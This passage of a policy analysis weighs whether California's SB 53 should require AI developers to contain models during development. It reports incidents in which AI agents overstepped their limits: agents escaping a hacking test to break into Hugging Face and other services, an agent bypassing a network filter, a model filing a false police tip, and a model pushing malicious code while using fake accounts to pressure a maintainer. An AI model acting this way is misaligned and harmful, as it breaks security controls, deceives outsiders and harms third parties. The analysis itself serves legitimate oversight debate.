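Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the individual edits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". A spokesperson for Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details less than two weeks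 later.

There is a reasonable case for requiring actual harm. Companies constantly face attempted intrusions, and agents produce a great deal of activity that might look suspicious. Lindsay said investigators were going through billions of agent actions from OpenAI's incident. If the law covered every attempt to get past a control, companies might send the state so many reports that it missed the serious ones. Death and injury are also easier to establish than "loss of control", so a company can tell when it has to report. And an agency that deals with emergencies wants to hear about events that call for a response.

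However, the harm test works badly for stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a model can remove its safeguards by retraining it. The injury might happen months after the theft, through an attack nobody could trace to the stolen copy, and by then the authorities would have lost their best chance to warn anyone. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag" for the same reason.

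The harm test also fits poorly with the purpose of the law. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. Near misses are some of the best evidence because they show how safeguards fail before anybody gets hurt. The Legislature also found, in the law's text, that timely reports help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public. A model can show a dangerous ability without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did in July.

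The Office of Emergency Services is right that not every incident should be reportable, but lawmakers could have kept the number of reports manageable without requiring an injury. They could, for example, have required a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. The AI companies have disclosed perhaps a dozen such cases from 2026. Even the 80 or more losses of control that Bonta attributes to OpenAI in the complaint would not overwhelm an office that asks for a short statement about each.

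### What OpenAI's wording would cover

The Hugging Face intrusion easily meets both of OpenAI's definitions, because the agents got past another company's security and copied private code. But the notice requirement in the September proposal would not have helped Hugging Face stop the attack, because OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until a week after the intrusion had ended.

OpenAI's definitions are harder to apply to the other accounts its agents entered that month. The agents logged in to four services with exposed credentials. Using a stranger's password is plainly unauthorised, but a company could say that the login page worked as intended and that its model had not circumvented anything. It is also unclear whether the "affected party" would be the service or the account holder. When agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal's cloud, Modal's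 own platform was intact, so OpenAI would presumably owe notice to the customer.

The August definition excludes some serious conduct because it joins its conditions with "and". It would not cover a model that broke into a website and replaced its contents without being able to read anything confidential. In May, agents hijacked a German website, which may be an example. Read literally, the definition would also exclude a model that deleted an organisation's public records. In September OpenAI mostly fixed this by adding "protected systems" and the acts of altering and destroying to the list. Both definitions would exclude a model that found confidential files on a server with no password, because it would have had no security control to get past.

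Anthropic's incidents are a useful check because they involved no escape. Guru told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its model, Claude, got into the live systems of real organisations. An outside company was running the tests and had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the real organisations' names were very similar to those of the fictional targets. Claude used basic techniques, and no customer data was affected.

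Claude may have believed it had permission, but the organisations had not given any, so its access was unauthorised in the ordinary sense. Whether the September proposal would cover the incident depends on whether the access was "material", a term OpenAI does not define. Entering an organisation's live infrastructure should count even if the model took nothing, though a company's lawyers might disagree. The proposal refers to a company's "models", so unlike the August definition, it would also cover the one that was not a frontier model. Anthropic notified the organisations, though no law of this kind required it to.

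OpenAI's definitions are weakest on failures inside the developer's own network. Its cybersecurity request is meant to prevent events like the 19 July attack on OpenAI's research cluster and the September incident in which an agent bypassed a network filter to consult a public chatbot, but neither involved a third party. If California adopted OpenAI's security requirement and both of its incident definitions, a company could break the requirement repeatedly without having to tell anyone.

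### A false police tip and a malicious code submission

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on actions Claude had taken on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

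A tip form is open to anyone, so Claude did not bypass any security control, and it obtained no confidential information. The case meets neither part of either OpenAI definition, so Anthropic would not have had to notify anyone. SB 53 would not require a report either, because nobody was hurt and the statute covers only deception of the developer, while Claude deceived the police. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not be a frontier model.

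The tip did little practical damage, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police clearly had an interest in knowing that the tip came from a machine, which made them an affected party in the ordinary sense.

The other case comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran the same month, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

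OpenAI's two definitions differ on this case. Many software projects accept proposed changes from anyone, so submitting code does not bypass a control. But the maintainer's review is arguably a control, and the model used fake accounts to try to get malicious code through it. If such code got through, it could expose the confidential information of people who installed the software. The August definition covers conduct that "could" have these effects, so on a fair reading a monitor should look for it. The September definition applies only if the model actually circumvented security and materially affected a system or information. If the maintainer rejected the code, neither happened, and nobody would have to tell the maintainer that the accounts pressuring them belonged to an AI model.

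Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but SB 53's deception category would not apply because the model was deceiving the maintainer rather than its developer. It is also unclear who would have to act under OpenAI's proposal. The developer would have to give notice, but UK AISI ran the test and might learn what happened first.

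To cover both cases, a definition would have to include deceiving or pressuring outsiders, even through a channel open to everyone. Lawmakers could require notice whenever a model in development takes an unauthorised action that materially affects a person or organisation outside the company. This wording is vaguer than OpenAI's, and companies would argue about what "materially" means. It would still exclude most trivial events, such as a model loading a web page it was not supposed to visit.

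### Whether the public should be told

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the law should force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's post 18 days later asked for monitoring but did not mention disclosure. OpenAI's September proposal would give victims, but not the public, a right to be told.

An immediate public announcement could reveal a flaw before anybody has fixed it and might expose the victim to copycat attacks, so there are reasons to tell the victim first. A short delay before the public announcement would avoid most of these problems. The stronger objection to public disclosure is that companies may look less hard for incidents if each one brings bad publicity, so a disclosure rule would work best alongside a duty to monitor.

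Public disclosure has already led one company to find incidents it had missed. Guru told the hearing that Anthropic searched its test logs because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic would have had no reason to look, and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered might never have found out.

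## Arguments for and against putting the duty into state law

The case for making containment a legal duty in California has four premises:

1. Models can do serious harm before their developers release them.
2. Some developers will not guard against this unless the law requires it.
3. A law can state the duty in a way that makes a difference.
4. California should act before Congress does.

OpenAI did not present its request this way, but most objections to it deny only one of these premises. U.S. Representative Ro Khanna of California, for example, wants government to regulate how companies train their models but thinks the federal government should do it.

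### Whether models can do serious harm before release

In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, Scott Wiener's earlier and stricter AI safety bill. Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". No developer had then disclosed anything like the Hugging Face break-in. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* recounted, and Meta had disclosed a case too. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered that model.

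One can still doubt that the harm was serious, since the break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) took some comfort from the summer's breaches, arguing that they make it unlikely AI will catch humanity wildly off guard.

But the damage was small mainly because the agents were only trying to find out how OpenAI scored a test. They had administrator-level access and could presumably have wiped the data they copied. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped them. Early warnings also help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June.

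Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe but wrote that any state approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Such a standard is hard to meet. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly quoted a warning that early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The July break-in is about as good as evidence gets here, because it was a real failure that did tolerable harm. It supports a rule about containing models that can hack, but is much weaker evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

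Nathan Calvin of Encode, who often criticises OpenAI, welcomed this part of its request. According to The Next Web, he wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to have OpenAI say so. SB 53 partly supports his point about policymakers, as its findings, in AGORA's copy of the law, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts".

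The Next Web also reports a more cynical view from Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, that OpenAI gets to say its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI does have something to gain from this. It and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors may like the idea of a very powerful model.

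The charge has some force for Astra, since most of the evidence about its hacking ability comes from OpenAI, but little for the break-in. Hugging Face found and announced the attack before anyone knew whose models were responsible, and outside investigators later read transcripts in which the agents discussed it. The Attorney General also sued OpenAI, which makes a publicity motive less plausible.

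### Whether companies would contain their models anyway

The best evidence that California doesn't need a law is that, without one, OpenAI has extended its monitoring, isolated its research systems and paused some training since July, at considerable cost. Albergotti gives a reason to expect companies to keep this up: "Safety is the product." OpenAI knows it will not last long if its products are unreliable, so it has to solve the problem of misbehaving models.

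But OpenAI took these steps only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Before that, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include its hacking tests. OpenAI misjudged where the danger was even though it was motivated and well equipped.

Companies also have a weaker commercial incentive to prevent incidents in tests than in products. OpenAI's customers never used the research model that did most of the hacking, and the harm fell on Hugging Face. A company has much less business reason to prevent an incident if its customers won't hear about it. Albergotti's argument therefore works best if companies have to disclose their failures, which they mostly don't have to do at present.

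OpenAI is also only one company. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that they still saw a need for government intervention after OpenAI's pause, because only the leading companies can spare the time to pause. The employee doubted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "would ever slow down voluntarily".

The employee had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

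The remark about xAI is a guess by a competitor's employee, and The Next Web offers no evidence about xAI's practices. *Altman, Musk Back Amodei's AI Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled support in September for Amodei's call for slower development. This support doesn't really answer the employee, because a company can sincerely favour a slowdown that binds everyone and still refuse to go first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives in roughly this position, urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field.

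The employee's argument applies to containment, though less strongly than to a general slowdown. A company could in principle train as fast as ever inside a better sandbox, but OpenAI found that building one meant stopping a lot of work, and that delay will hurt a company that is behind more than one that is ahead.

The leading companies' disagreement about what safety requires is better evidence. OpenAI announced its August pause a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies could have been right about their own laboratories, but nobody outside them could check.

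Voluntary commitments can also change. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities but softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI could loosen its new controls if a competitor caught up. There is good evidence that voluntary containment came late and varies between companies, but not that any particular company would refuse it.

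### Whether a duty without outside auditors would help

SB 53 does not require outside audits. It requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the developer could report that it hardly uses them. If legislators only added containment to the topics in the framework, the company would write the plan, carry it out and judge its own compliance.

Before SB 53 became law, critics questioned how well it could be enforced. After lawmakers dropped the audit requirement, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement as more "trust" than "verify", since catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company reporting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly predicted that enforcement would rely on press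 reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Self-reporting works especially badly for containment, because a failure can happen entirely on the company's own machines. When access is voluntary, a company can also limit what outside investigators examine. In the outside investigation of the July break-in, OpenAI put the performance of its safeguards off limits and restricted the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May. Calvin told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but that their report didn't really address OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when. An auditor with a legal right of access could have asked about those failures.

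A duty without auditors would still have some value. Transformer notes that published safety policies create a record for later lawsuits, which could help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care. The Attorney General's lawsuit already relies partly on the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies. A written containment plan would therefore be useful once a failure became public, though it would do little to expose a failure that a company kept quiet.

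Auditors would not have solved the whole problem either. An auditor who checked OpenAI's practice against its plan in June 2026 might have passed the company, because the hacking tests ran much as OpenAI had designed them. A company can pass such an audit by following a weak plan, so critics who want auditors should also want a minimum standard for the plan.

OpenAI has come to favour independent audits. In July, Lehane listed them among the essential elements of a state law, and in September OpenAI endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and auditors. But in the published part of its request on SB 53, OpenAI doesn't ask for independent audits.

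### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener thinks the bill Newsom vetoed would have dealt with the July incident. That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as some models that developers made by retraining them. Before training began, a developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it.

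From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale caused by a lightly supervised model whose conduct would be a crime if a person did it.

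SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, but it didn't contain the duty OpenAI now wants. Its cybersecurity clause covered unauthorised access to a model, misuse and unsafe changes, which are mostly threats from people. Two of its strongest provisions required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it and barred them from using it if the risk was unreasonable, but both applied only to uses "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. The company would have called it reasonable, and its critics would have replied that a hacking test with the safeguards off and no monitoring was not.

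Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several things could trigger the bill. The bill's reporting provision best supports this claim. A developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of several listed means. These included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both fit the July incident fairly well. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 did not require loss of control to cause an injury, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations.

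The remaining question is whether the break-in demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents attacking a company's live systems for days seems like enough, so Wiener is probably right about coverage, though a developer's lawyers would have argued that copying code from Hugging Face is far less serious than crippling a power grid.

Reporting alone would have achieved little, since OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a day after linking it to its agents and well within the 72-hour limit. An earlier report could have mattered more. OpenAI learned on 5 July that agents had taken control of its package service. If that counted as a critical failure of controls, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The Attorney General's office could hardly have stopped the attack in that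 time, but OpenAI's leaders would have had to learn enough about the agents' behaviour to describe it.

Calvin argues that SB 1047 would have required companies to do more to prevent this kind of loss of control, and would have started the work on mandatory audits. This larger claim is plausible but harder to establish. The bill required annual audits from 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by very roughly two years.

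SB 1047's penalties would have been larger. For a first violation that harmed property, it would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a newly trained model whose computing power cost more than $100 million, the maximum would have been more than $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state could also have sought damages and court orders.

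Newsom's office did not accept the criticism. A spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that its inquiry "ignores" the governor's signing of SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Her reply doesn't address whether SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but it is a fairly good argument for OpenAI's request, since models that break out of their tests are an evolving threat. SB 53's annual review concerns only the definitions of who and what the law covers, so a new duty would still need a new bill.

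One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so a containment duty limited to frontier models would not have applied to it.

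### The cost to smaller companies

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers, which may be less able to afford compliance, would have to pay for staff, technology, internal policies and review committees, all of which slow development. Kimura's criticism is more credible because his company specialises in systems for controlling AI and would presumably gain customers from such a rule.

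OpenAI made the same point when it wanted fewer state rules. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the company wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

SB 53's revenue threshold addresses part of the objection. Start-ups would not bear the containment duty if legislators put it in the framework, which only large frontier developers must have. Lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill, Transformer reports. OpenAI also seems to want such a limit. Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, not to start-ups.

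The revenue threshold does not help a company just above it. Some containment costs, such as monitoring, grow with the amount of computing a company does. Others, such as designing a secure sandbox or keeping a response team on call, are nearly as high for a small laboratory as for a large one. These would be a much greater burden for a developer with $600 million in revenue than for OpenAI. OpenAI has also already paid for much of this work, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not started.

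Exempting smaller companies also has a drawback, because a start-up's model can break into other people's computers as easily as a large company's can. Legislators could reduce both problems by basing the duty on what a model can do. A small company would then need strong containment only if it trained a model that was good at hacking. Containment would be expensive for that company, but it is hard to see why Hugging Face should bear the risk instead.

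Kimura said the rules might give OpenAI an advantage and might also be necessary. He did not conclude that California should reject the proposal.

A broader version of the objection is that California regulates badly. In 2025, Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* pointed to the state's experience with housing and long legal battles, and warned that companies could leave. Anthropic replied that SB 53 would only formalise what it and other developers already did. That was a good defence of a transparency law, but it is a weaker defence of a containment duty, which is proposed because existing practice was not good enough.

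### Whether California should act before Congress

Khanna opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and told Mission Local after the break-in that he did not regret it. "The better way to regulate it is at the federal level," he said. He wants a national AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, which he called "the exact issue" behind the incident. OpenAI's findings give some support to his claim about the cause, since probing out of bounds became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model.

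There is a good case for a federal rule. OpenAI (2024) argued in its letter against SB 1047 that federal agencies have the technical expertise to manage risks to national security, and that states would dilute a small pool of experts by competing for them. A federal agency could also use classified information about how attackers operate. A developer's computers may be in several states, and the systems its models attack could be anywhere.

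OpenAI has also argued that state laws help China. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, August 2025) said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit when inconsistent rules burdened their US competitors. Chinese companies would be no more likely to obey an act of Congress, so this is an argument for consistent or lighter rules, whoever makes them.

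One reply to Khanna is that Congress has not acted. Newsom conceded in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially without federal action. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake because national security depends on planning before an attack.

Congress has serious proposals before it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft would be considerably tougher than SB 53. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two representatives argued for a single national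 standard that state attorneys general could help enforce. But Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that Trahan also said after the break-in that Congress was "struggling to keep up".

If Congress passes a strong law soon, an amendment to SB 53 will have been useful only briefly, and companies will have duplicated some work. If Congress does not, waiting for it will leave models in training with little legal oversight for as long as the delay lasts. Amending SB 53 shortly before Congress acts would do much less harm than waiting for a federal law that is slow to come, provided that the federal law can replace the state rule smoothly.

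SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer can then comply with those rules instead. This provision currently covers only incident reporting, but legislators could write a similar one for containment.

Lehane's writing shows a shift in OpenAI's view of the states' role. In July he worried about "policy creep", in which extra provisions would produce a patchwork of laws that were hard to enforce and took money away from safety. He also warned against "mission creep", in which states took on highly technical reviews that he thought were better left to federal experts. On 9 September he still wanted states to converge on common safeguards, but added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

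The two statements are compatible in principle, since states can move together towards stricter rules. But OpenAI's August request was an addition of the kind he had warned about in July. The change makes sense given what OpenAI had learned in between, though it makes it harder for the company to object when others propose additions.

The extent to which the duty would create a patchwork of state rules depends on its form. If each state only required a company to describe its containment measures and follow that description, one document could satisfy all of them. If California's Department of Technology and New York each set their own standard for sandboxes, companies might have to meet both, and the states would be doing the kind of technical work that Lehane wanted to leave to the federal government. His July warnings therefore support the weaker version of the duty, which is also the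 most open to the complaint that it relies on a company's word.

### OpenAI's changes of position since 2024

OpenAI sent its letter opposing SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, exactly two years before its request to amend SB 53. In the letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that Washington should regulate frontier models and that states should handle subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for national security risks. But that objection was about who would enforce the rules, and he said little against the rules themselves.

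By August 2025 OpenAI was prepared to accept a state law on terms lenient to developers. Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would apparently have satisfied California without doing anything more.

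The proposal had some basis on security, where the European code is more specific than SB 53. But the code does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full, and publication was the main purpose of California's law. According to Fortune (2025), Calvin argued that the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

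After Newsom signed SB 53, Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. Calvin said this was deeply at odds with his experience, and his organisation publicly accused the company of intimidation tactics.

OpenAI's position moved further in 2026. On 2 June it published a blueprint for federal regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places the publication in the same week as Altman's meetings with congressional leaders. By mid-July OpenAI was praising the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a national standard. The August request followed, and in September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

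OpenAI has always preferred federal regulation, and since at least 2025 it has asked states to spare small developers. But it now wants states to do more until federal rules are in place. The Hugging Face break-in cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI already supported state safety laws before it knew that its models were responsible. The break-in may well explain why the company began asking specifically for rules on containment.

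Another explanation is more political. With three states already regulating frontier models and Congress considering it, OpenAI could expect rules of some kind and had good reason to help write them. The public record fits either explanation, and both could be true.

### What OpenAI's motives can and cannot show

Calvin called OpenAI's August post a good clarification but found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given the company's behavior at the time. He also questioned the term "reverse federalism", saying it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

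Brundage now leads AVERI, an institute he launched in January 2026 that works on independent auditing of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He wrote in the Guardian that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He added that some of those now asking for regulation were pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

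Both criticisms of OpenAI's record are fair, but neither is an argument against a containment duty. Both men want stricter rules than California has. If OpenAI is asking for a rule it would once have opposed, Brundage's complaint is a reason to hold the company to its request.

OpenAI's motives don't affect whether its models broke into Hugging Face, or whether a better sandbox would have contained them. They matter more for claims where OpenAI is the only source, such as its estimate that its August monitoring system would have caught the break-in more than a day early. Legislators who plan to rely on such a figure should have someone outside OpenAI check it.

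OpenAI's motives also matter because its request is vague. A company that mainly wanted credit would be content with a duty to publish a plan, with no auditors and a maximum fine of $1 million, while one that wanted to bind its competitors, or was worried about what they might do, would want stricter rules. By September, OpenAI supported an audit requirement in legislation under consideration in Massachusetts, which suggests it prefers the stricter approach on audits. It has not said publicly whether SB 53's fines should be higher.

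## How the requirement could become law

California's 2026 legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI made its request, without any action on it. The state's constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before its final vote, so legislators would have had about a week to find a bill they could rewrite, agree on the wording and publish it. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported at the time that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through. Neither Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Wiener responded to Politico's request for comment.

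No bill to amend SB 53 seems to have emerged in those ten days. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a round-up by the law firm Wiley, lists 19 AI bills that passed, none of which amends SB 53. The list is selective, but lawyers who advise technology companies would probably have included a change to the state's main law on frontier models.

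OpenAI risked little by asking for a change that had so little chance of passing that year. But the company was still investigating the break-in in August, so it might have struggled to say what it wanted much earlier. Whether it supports a detailed bill in 2027 will better show how much it wants the change.

### Newsom's recommendations

Newsom's administration has since proposed a much stronger plan than OpenAI's. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety, and he released them in Washington on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which is based on the governor's announcement, reports that the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testers would check models at every stage of training, development and deployment.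 The plan also includes wider incident reporting, "verified risk-containment protocols" and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

OpenAI asked for stronger protections without saying who would decide whether they were strong enough. Under Newsom's plan, a company's own engineers would no longer have the final say on whether a sandbox was adequate. The plan is closest to requiring developers to meet a named standard, but it adds outside verification.

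Newsom's baseline standards would also apply to all AI companies, whereas Lehane wants frontier safety rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Newsom's standards would include the start-ups that SB 53 exempts from publishing a framework, which would probably provoke much more opposition.

The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, does not have to adopt them. They may still influence the Legislature, partly because the agency that prepared them consulted the Office of Emergency Services. In September that office was defending SB 53's narrow reporting rules, so its involvement in a plan for wider reporting suggests that the state's position has changed.

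### Bills in the new session

At an Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan said her colleagues would put forward "a package of bills that is comprehensive in its protection of our communities" as soon as they were back in session, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. She did not commit to OpenAI's wording, and legislators invited AI companies to help write the new rules.

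California senators introduced the first bills on 7 December, as the new session opened. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans. One of the bills is by Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is also suing OpenAI over the July break-in. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that this bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and the laboratories would have to file independently verified safety reports every month.

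The Becker–Bonta bill mainly concerns the speed of AI development, while OpenAI's request concerns its security. A laboratory could stay under the cap and still run a hacking test in an insecure sandbox. The monthly reports could help if they had to describe containment failures, since by default SB 53 requires only quarterly summaries, which nobody outside the company has to check. Safety standards could also cover containment, but legislators would have to add that, and the published descriptions do not present the package as an amendment to SB 53.

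Of the state routes, only a new bill can deliver everything OpenAI asked for, along with the penalties and deadlines missing from its proposal. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the break-in. An urgency clause would make it effective immediately, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The new governor could also veto the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

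A court might act sooner against OpenAI alone. Bonta's lawsuit seeks an injunction, and a judge could order the company to monitor and isolate its tests, or the two sides could agree to those terms in a settlement. The terms would not bind other developers. Leathley, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October to suggest a broader role for courts, which it said should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

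### The first annual review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) described this role more broadly when Newsom signed the law, announcing that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law". Under the statute, the department has no mandate to propose a containment duty, and only the Legislature can adopt its recommendations.

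New definitions could still make a later security duty work better. The department could recommend that "frontier model" cover a model from the start of training if the developer intends the run to pass the computing threshold, which would remove the doubt about whether models partway through pretraining count. The department could also recommend a lower threshold, as Anthropic's Kyla Guru floated in August.

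The department would have more trouble recommending a threshold based on ability. SB 53 tells it to consider whether a developer can work out before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Hacking ability is harder to predict and verify than computing power. The department could keep the computing threshold and also cover models that score above a certain level on a hacking test. A small but dangerous model would then come under the law partway through its development.

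In their November study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors discuss the same choice of which companies to cover, as well as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. They support what they call the law's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and the state checks their claims. But they write that further measures should follow SB 53, and their summary lists three needs: a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models, enough information for the government about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

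None of the three recommendations covers security during development, although the first two would help a state enforce it. The recommendation on incidents fits the July case well, because the Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The study's general approach fits less well, because the state cannot verify a claim about containment that a company has never had to make, and SB 53 does not expressly require companies to make one.

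Several people who worked on the study later joined organisations with a stake in its subject. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, co-author Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Cuéllar also helped lead the 2025 report for Newsom that first set out "trust but verify", so he was partly assessing his own idea. These ties warrant some caution about the study's support for letting companies design their own practices. They matter less for its call for fuller incident reporting, which would give AI companies more work.

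### Independent assessors and registered auditors

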